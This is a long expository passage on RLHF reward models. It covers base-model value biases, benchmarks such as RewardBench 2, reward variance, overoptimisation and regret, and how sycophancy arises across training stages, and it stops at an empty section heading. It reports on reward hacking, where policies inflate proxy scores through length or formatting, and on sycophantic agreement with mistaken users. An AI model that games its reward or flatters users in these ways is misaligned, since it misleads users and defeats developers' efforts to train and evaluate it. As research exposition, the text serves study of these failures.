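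The base models showed the same difference before they became reward models. Llama gave a higher probability to agency words as the best thing, and Gemma gave a higher probability to communion words. Christian and colleagues found this in versions trained to follow instructions and in the versions before that training.

They also compared whole vocabularies by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. Run backwards, the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives the reward that would turn one model into the other, which is proportional to log(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities the two models give an answer. This exaggerates differences between answers that neither model would ever give, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

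score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

A word whose probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.01% has a log ratio of 4.6 but a weighted score of only 0.0002. One that rises from 20% to 60% has a log ratio of 1.1 and a weighted score of 0.44. In the comparison from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Gemma and Llama models compared, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

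### Same labels, different base

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using the same labels and settings, on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two reward models was largest at the start and narrowed early in training, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". But the rankings settled after about a third of the training, and a gap remained.

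The researchers also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset, and the gap shrank as the number of pairs increased. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the difference between Gemma and Llama. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap to the other two remained after training on 106,000 pairs. With the 77,000-pair dataset, that gap may have grown.

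Another group's reward models still showed a large difference between Gemma and Llama after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of parameters added to the base model. Training all parameters might remove more of the difference, but they didn't test this.

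Changing only the reward model's starting point changed the scores, so by the substitution test the difference comes from the reward model. This doesn't show that either ranking is wrong, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is the correct answer. The researchers didn't train policies to see how much the difference would affect ordinary conversations. Most of their evidence comes from one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

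Ordinary preference data probably contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is better than freedom. The labels then don't determine the ranking, just as they didn't determine whether correctness or length mattered in the earlier example, so the ranking comes from the base model. If so, far fewer than 100,000 pairs should narrow the difference when the labels are on questions about values, though Christian and colleagues didn't try this. Developers could look for such questions by training reward models on two different bases with the same labels and checking where their rankings differ. This would miss a bias that both base models had learned from similar text.

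## Whether a better reward model gives a better policy

A fault in a reward model affects users only through the answers it selects or the policy it trains. The most direct way to compare reward models would be to train a policy with each one, but that takes a lot of compute, so developers usually measure pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs. This assumes that the most accurate reward model will also give the best results, which holds fairly well for best-of-N and much less well for reinforcement learning.

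### Errors in the test labels

Pairwise accuracy measures agreement with labels, and test labels contain mistakes too. If a reward model ranks a share a of pairs correctly and a share ε of the test labels is wrong at random, the flip formula used earlier for training labels gives:

measured accuracy = a(1 − 2ε) + ε

When 20% of the test labels are wrong (ε = 0.2), a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly gets a measured accuracy of 74%, and a perfect one gets only 80%. The label errors also shrink differences between models, so a true lead of 2 points is measured as 1.2, which is less than the typical sampling error of 1.4 points for a test with 1,000 pairs.

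Developers who know ε can reverse the formula, but only if the errors are random. Suppose the longer answer is worse in 20% of pairs, and the test labels mark it as better in all of them but are right everywhere else. A perfect reward model still scores 80%. A reward model with the same bias towards length scores 100%, although it ranks only 80% of pairs correctly, so the test would rank the biased model above the perfect one.

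### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by using mostly tasks whose answers can be checked. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. About 70% are messages from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. For an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks whether the answer complies. For factual questions, two language models judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept only the answers on which they agreed. The labels may still contain mistakes that both judges made.

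On most of the test's items, a reward model scores one correct answer and three wrong ones, and passes only if the correct answer scores highest, so guessing would pass 25% of the time. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pass about 73% of these items if its mistakes were independent (0.9³). Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench.

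The questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", also test the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores, which accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't measure. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts the results of using it. For best-of-N, they used Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark results of the answers they selected.

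For reinforcement learning, the same Tulu policy was trained using PPO with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained on the same preference data by direct preference optimisation (DPO), without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

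How the researchers measured the results may explain some of this plateau. They reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's training runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would keep its best score. The nine tasks also may not have measured some differences, such as those in tone or honesty.

PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models. Tulu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, yet reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even when they scored near the top of RewardBench 2. Results also fell, though less, when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used for PPO. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap caused by different starting models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring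 reward model to their own base model, instead of using the released reward model directly.

Reward model errors probably do less harm in best-of-N, because all 16 answers come from the unchanged policy. During reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so it can end up producing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

### Equal scores, different policies

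Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *R-Align*. They compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two generative reward models (language models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer). The two had nearly the same accuracy on three test sets, and the researchers used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

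They suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for the wrong reason. In their illustration, a user says they froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained by this judge could learn to use bullet points and ignore the user's feelings. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the labels, and how often the reasoning behind a matching choice differed from a reference explanation.

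| Test set | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B, different reasoning | RRM-32B, different reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The results clearly show that training with similarly accurate reward models can have opposite outcomes, but the reason is less certain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them, so it may have marked some sound reasons as wrong because they differed from its own. Qwen3-14B is also from the same model family as the policy, and a shared origin was an advantage in the Tulu experiments.

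Most of the models that Lai and colleagues tested matched around 90% of the labels in RewardBench 2, but none matched more than 69.8% in PPE-Preference, where the labels come from human preferences. The pairs in PPE-Preference may be harder, but annotators who disagreed with each other or were careless could also have kept every model's score this low.

Reward models of different sizes can also fail differently. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores largely by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Better reward models generally had higher RewardBench scores, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better policy. Better benchmarks may predict policy performance more reliably. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its scores correlate much more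 strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks, though the paper is evaluating its own benchmark.

### Accuracy and reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify a reason why even a perfectly accurate reward model can be bad for training. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the scores of answers that the policy produces. If those scores are almost identical, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

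They define accuracy for a prompt x as the probability that the reward model r and the target reward r_G order two answers the same way:

acc(r) = P[sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(r_G(x, y) − r_G(x, y′))]

The pair y, y′ can come from any chosen source, such as a benchmark or the policy itself. Reward variance is defined for a particular policy π:

Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²]

Here y is an answer sampled from π, and r̄ is the average score of such answers. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers. It therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores but not on whether the answers are ranked correctly, which is all that accuracy measures.

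For example, suppose a policy gives a bad answer 49.5% of the time, a good answer 49.5% of the time and the best answer 1% of the time:

| | Probability | Target reward | Accurate reward model | Misranking reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good answer | 0.495 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Best answer | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
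| Reward variance | | | 0.0098 | 0.249 |

The accurate reward model gives nearly the same score to the two answers that make up 99% of the output. Its average score is 0.015, close to both of those scores, so training at first moves very little probability from the bad answer to the good one. The misranking model's average is 0.504, so it strongly favours the good answer over the bad one. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, the average target reward initially rises about 93 times as fast with the misranking model.

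The misranking model's advantage doesn't last. Without a KL penalty, it eventually leads the policy to give only the good answer, with a target reward of 0.9, while the accurate model leads it to the best answer. For best-of-4, the accurate model is slightly better from the start, selecting answers worth 0.850 on average, compared with 0.846 for the misranking model. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

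### Three theorems about training speed

Razin and colleagues measure speed by t_γ, the training time needed to raise the policy's average target reward by γ. They prove three results, assuming very small training steps and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples.

Low reward variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is:

t_γ ≥ c · V^(−1/3)

V is the reward variance for the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, and c depends on γ, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the policy's network. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The formula holds for language models in general, and for the proxy reward as well as the target reward. The proof shows that when scores barely differ, the gradient is small and can't grow quickly, so the policy can't soon reach a region where training is faster. In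 the example above, the variances differ by a factor of 25, so the minimum times differ by a factor of only about 3, but the actual times can differ by much more.

A perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than an almost completely inaccurate one. For any initial policy π₀, there are reward models r and r′ such that:

- acc(r) = 1, but t_γ under r can be arbitrarily large.
- acc(r′) ≤ 2/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible answers, but t_γ under r′ is at most proportional to 1/π₀(y*), where y* is an answer whose target reward exceeds the initial average by more than γ.

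One can construct r by ranking the answers correctly but giving all the likely ones similar scores. The inaccurate model r′ scores y* far above every other answer and can rank the others wrongly.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. There are reward models r and r′ and two groups of initial policies, Π and Π′, for which:

- if π₀ is in Π, t_γ is bounded under r and can be arbitrarily large under r′
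- if π₀ is in Π′, t_γ is bounded under r′ and can be arbitrarily large under r

For instance, r might reward only one good answer and r′ only a different one. A policy that almost never produces the answer rewarded by r′ can learn little from r′. So a single ranking of reward models can't be right for every policy.

The results about inaccurate reward models and about different policies assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer. They show that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Razin and colleagues stress that high accuracy doesn't make a reward model bad for training, because at almost any level of accuracy some reward models work well and others don't.

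### The experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward model and relabelled answers from UltraFeedback with it. They trained five reward models on the new labels. These differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, that had pairs sampled from the initial policy, while the remaining prompts kept UltraFeedback's own answers. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the gaps between the gold scores while keeping the order. After putting all scores on a common scale, they used each of the six reward models, and the gold reward, to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model.

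| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model with 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Model with 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model with 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Model with 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

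The reward model with compressed gaps raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on a proxy reward model worked better than training on the gold reward directly. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation with the increase, at 0.94.

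These correlations are rough because they come from only six reward models, and the deliberately compressed model probably accounts for much of the negative correlation with accuracy. Among the five trained models, on-policy accuracy and reward variance fall together, so comparing these models doesn't show which of the two matters. The compressed model is better evidence for the effect of variance, because it ranks every pair correctly and the policy trained with it still improves slowly.

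The benefit of a less accurate reward model applies to short training runs. Razin and colleagues caution that inaccurate models are usually more prone to reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward without gaining target reward. In longer runs with a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Reward models that were accurate off-policy but inaccurate on-policy tended to cause this problem, and a benchmark that uses other models' answers could easily miss it.

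Another experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. Which reward model raised gold reward the most depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold reward.

Multiplying all scores by 10 would multiply the reward variance by 100, but it would also amplify the noise in the gradient, which real training estimates from a limited number of answers. In preliminary tests, scaling didn't change the pattern. Training reward models to leave larger gaps between answers' scores might help, but Razin and colleagues leave open how best to do so.

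### Which ranking errors matter

Some ranking errors hardly affect training. Shang and colleagues point out that an answer usually loses probability if its score is below the policy's average score, even if the answer's score is too high. They therefore proposed a version of accuracy that ignores an error when every rejected answer scores below this average. To test it, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation was below 0.4, and in some settings negative, so the measure is not yet a reliable way to choose a reward model.

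Errors on rare answers also do little harm at first. Shang and colleagues proved that if a reward model is wrong only about answers that are rare enough, training produces almost the same policy as it would with correct rewards. In the proof, however, the threshold for "rare enough" becomes exponentially stricter as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run can become serious in a long one.

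### Overoptimisation

In the worked example used to introduce the substitution test, a policy gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities of 30%, 40%, 29% and 1%. Their target rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the reward model scores the first three correctly but gives D a 3. With best-of-N, the effect of this single error depends on N:

| N | Chance of selecting D | Average proxy reward | Average target reward |
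|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 7% | 1.99 | 1.72 |
| 64 | 47% | 2.47 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.92 | −0.77 |

The proxy reward rises throughout as N increases. A larger sample mainly helps the reward model find A up to N = 7, and D beyond that.

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern systematically in 2022. Their formula for best-of-N sampling is R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. They chose it using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak gain.

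For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

R = d(α − β log d)

The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The value of α was almost the same for all sizes of reward model, while β was smaller for larger ones, so a larger reward model allowed the policy to move further before the gold reward fell. Reinforcement learning reached the same improvement and the same amount of overoptimisation at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, so a KL divergence that is safe with reinforcement learning can be excessive with best-of-N.

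More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same data did not improve the gold reward, but using four times as much data improved it substantially. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward achieved at a given distance from the initial policy. It acted much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

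Random errors in the scores can't fully explain the decline. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, selecting for a high proxy score raises the gold reward by a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy reward:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The policy gains less than the proxy reward indicates, but its gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline requires either a different kind of noise or some other problem, such as errors concentrated in unusual answers, like the error on answer D in the example.

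### Later tests of overoptimisation

Policies trained without a learned reward model can show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied policies rewarded for meeting criteria in a rubric. After training on medical questions, a policy's gold score on a harder health benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The proxy score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar test with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods, which don't train a separate reward model, also get worse when the policy moves too far.

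Optimising against an imperfect reward model does not always make the policy worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example that adding a constant to every score is harmless. It also describes theoretical work in which harder optimisation can lead to steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on which answers are scored too high and how common those answers are.

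The amount of preference data also affects how far a policy can safely move. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gold reward grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory suggests that the allowed KL divergence should grow with log M, so ten times as many labels would allow only about 2.3 more units of divergence. In best-of-N, the divergence is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so developers could increase N roughly in proportion to the number of labels.

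These rules are approximate. For the smallest reward model, a formula using log M fitted almost as well as one using its square root, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. Aouad and colleagues added data by including more prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so their results don't show what happens when developers collect more labels on the same prompts.

### Low average error and high regret

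A reward model can be very accurate on average and still produce a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret, which is the difference in average target reward between the best possible policy and the trained one.

In the same four-answer example, the reward model overrates D by 4 points, but D makes up only 1% of the data, so the average error is 0.04. Without a KL penalty, the best policy according to the reward model always gives D. That policy has a target reward of −1, while always giving A would yield 2, so the regret is 3. If D made up only 0.01% of the data, the average error would fall to 0.0004, but the regret would still be 3.

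Low error does limit regret if the data cover the answers that the policies give. Suppose the average error on the data is δ, and neither the best policy nor the trained policy gives any answer more than C times as often as it appears in the data. The average error on each policy's answers is then at most Cδ. The reward model can underrate the best policy by at most Cδ and overrate the trained one by at most Cδ, so if the trained policy has the highest proxy reward:

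regret ≤ 2Cδ

If a policy always gives D, C is at least 100 when D makes up 1% of the data and at least 10,000 when D makes up 0.01%. The limit is therefore no lower in the second case, even though the average error is 100 times smaller. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which optimisation concentrates on answers whose scores are far too high, even if the reward model is accurate on average.

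A KL penalty helps if the overrated answer, D, is rare enough. If the initial policy gives D 0.01% of the time and the penalty weight β is 0.25, the best policy under the penalty gives it only about 2% of the time. But if the reward model scored D at 4 instead of 3, that share would rise to 49%. To choose a safe penalty, developers need to know how large the worst errors are as well as the average error.

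### Policies that fail under a correct reward

Even with a correct reward, a policy can fail to learn the right answer because it rarely produces it. Suppose the policy gives the only good answer to a prompt 0.01% of the time. If training samples eight answers per prompt, about 0.08% of these groups will include a good one. Algorithms such as RLOO, which Razin and colleagues used, compare each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group. If all eight are equally bad, the differences are zero and the comparison doesn't change the policy.

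The policy may also settle on a mediocre answer, as in the cases of stalling that Shang and colleagues analysed. How long it stays there depends partly on how it represents that answer and the best one. The policy may not get stuck if learning the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely. If learning the mediocre answer makes the best one less likely, the policy stays stuck longer and may never reach the best answer, even with a correct reward.

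The policy may also learn a rule that works only on the training prompts, which is called misgeneralisation. Suppose every training question about taking two medicines together involves a dangerous combination. A correct reward model gives high scores to warnings, and the policy learns to warn about any combination. After release, a user asks about two medicines that are safe together, and the policy warns against combining them. The reward model would have given that answer a low score, but the training prompts included no safe combinations.

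Developers can check for these failures by writing a good answer themselves and using the reward model to score both it and the policy's answer. If the policy's bad answer scores higher, the fault lies in the reward model or its labels. If the written answer scores higher, the reward model ranked this pair correctly, and the developers should look at the prompts and sampled answers from the policy's training. In the medicines example, they would need to add questions about safe combinations to the policy's training prompts.

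## Sycophancy traced through the three stages

Scoring a hand-written answer against the policy's own can locate a fault on one prompt, but finding the source of a behavior that appears across many prompts and models is harder. The best-studied example of such a behavior is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the medicines example, if a user writes that they are fairly sure the combination is safe, a sycophantic policy agrees, although it would have warned a user who asked neutrally.

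### Do annotators prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the annotators' choices from these differences. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

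The researchers then had crowdworkers choose between two answers to each of 266 misconceptions. One was the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic answers, and the other corrected the misconception and explained the mistake. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually chose the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, so their errors probably came more from being persuaded by wrong answers than from wanting to hear agreement.

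Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated claims by whether they were valid. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user. On a test set of 299 answers labelled by three researchers, its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority label 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

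| Dataset | Chosen answer agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. Its annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back on invalid moral claims, while Arena's voters clearly preferred agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't generally prefer flattery, and that the preference depends on who the annotators are, which claims they judge and what instructions they get. Sharma and colleagues tried to hold other qualities of the answers constant, but Bhattacharjee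 and colleagues did not, so people may have chosen some answers for other reasons.

### Do reward models exaggerate the preference?

By the substitution test, the reward model is at fault only if it favours agreement where the annotators would not.

The rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues included 100 prompts in which the user expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Human judges and reward models each favoured the more flattering response about half the time. But the models often disagreed with people on individual pairs, so they had not learned when people find agreement appropriate. Commercial chatbots acting as judges favoured the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time.

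Even if the labels are sound, a reward model could learn to overrate agreement, just as it can learn to overrate length. This could happen if most users in the labelled conversations are right, because the better answer would then usually agree with them.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement itself, because the bare corrections were also less informative.

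A further test replaced the reward model with a perfect judge of truthfulness. The researchers told a policy to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers per misconception and kept the highest-scoring one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers the Claude 2 reward model selected were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge. Most of the failures therefore came from the reward model or its labels. The rest came from the policy, which presumably produced no truthful answer to select.

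Replacing human annotators with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Google's Gemma, which judged answers by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted reward for it was positive.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how a judge's instructions can cause sycophancy. They selected 20 values likely to favour it, such as supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each rubric, and again with a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases with the original rubrics, 36.9% with the opposite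 ones and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Only the judge's instructions differed, so the reward caused this small difference. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight preference for agreement can turn into a strong habit. It assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. That optimum weights each answer's initial probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

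Suppose the initial policy agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and 62% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer to the correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives agreement a reward bonus of 0.5. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, so the share of agreeing answers becomes:

(0.2 × 7.4) / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8) ≈ 65%

This holds only if every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. The table varies the annotators' preference and the penalty, always starting from 20%.

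| Annotators who prefer agreement | Reward bonus | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | −0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 24% | 40% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 29% | 65% |
| 73% | 1 | 40% | 93% |

The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature was a preference of about 56%, and a preference of that size could double the rate of agreement. So a weak preference in the labels is poor evidence that the trained policy will be only weakly sycophantic. In the first row, where annotators prefer corrections, the same process reduces sycophancy.

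Real answers vary in other ways, so Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition. Let p be the initial share of agreeing answers, m₁ the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over corrections. Then:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The level it reaches also depends on the starting share. With the bonus and penalty used above, a policy that starts out agreeing with mistaken users 0.1% of the time would reach only 0.7%.

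When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers score higher on average, but when it is weak, a few very high scores can determine the outcome. Suppose half of the agreeing answers score 1, the other half score −1.2, and all corrections score 0. Agreeing answers then score lower on average, and with a strong penalty (β = 10) their share falls very slightly below 20%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.25), it rises to 87%, because training favours the half that scores 1.

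To connect the reward to the labels, Shapira and colleagues take every pair of an agreeing answer and a correction, and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward precisely when the average log-odds are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. For example, if they win nine pairs with 60% of the votes each and lose a tenth with 1%, the average log-odds are about −0.09. When the model fits only approximately, positive average log-odds still guarantee a higher average reward for agreement if they are large enough compared with the error.

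Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with the reward models. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

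The best-of-N result confirms that the average gap usually predicts the direction of change, which is unsurprising because selecting for a score should favour the answers that score higher. The experiments also leave out the labels, so the public reward models could have learned to favour agreement from labels that did not favour it. Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to errors in fitting the reward model, but their theory assumes that there are no such errors.

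Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

In the worked example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the bonus and keeps agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies no more sycophantic than the initial one. They did not train a policy with it. To use it, developers would need to detect which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by implying agreement without stating it.

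Correcting one bias can also cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two corrections for length bias that weakened the link between length and reward but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted longer answers. A crude penalty on agreement could similarly make a policy contradict users who are right.

### Sycophancy before preference training

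RLHF can only amplify agreement that the initial policy already produces. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Some forms then increased during training, but best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced others.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared training checkpoints of three open models. The table shows the models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning and then after preference training with DPO or a related method.

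| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image in advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on the advice test, raising scores from 41–53% to 75–84%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of earlier training data are more to blame than human preferences.

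*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect for OLMo 3 7B, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. The two studies used different tests, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such conflicts arise partly from how sycophancy is measured. Suppose a user's claim lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 1 in two models. A model that gave that answer a probability of 60% drops to 36% and changes its answer, while one that gave it 90% drops to 77% and keeps it. Training that only raised the probability a model initially gave the correct answer would therefore make the model look less sycophantic.

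Neither result settles whether human preferences cause sycophancy. The DPO study traced OLMo's increase largely to pairs whose chosen and rejected answers came from different models. The gap between those models' rates of sycophancy predicted the result, so the increase could occur without any annotator preferring agreement. On the other hand, if developers fine-tune on answers written by models trained on human preferences, those preferences could already be present after supervised fine-tuning.

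### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

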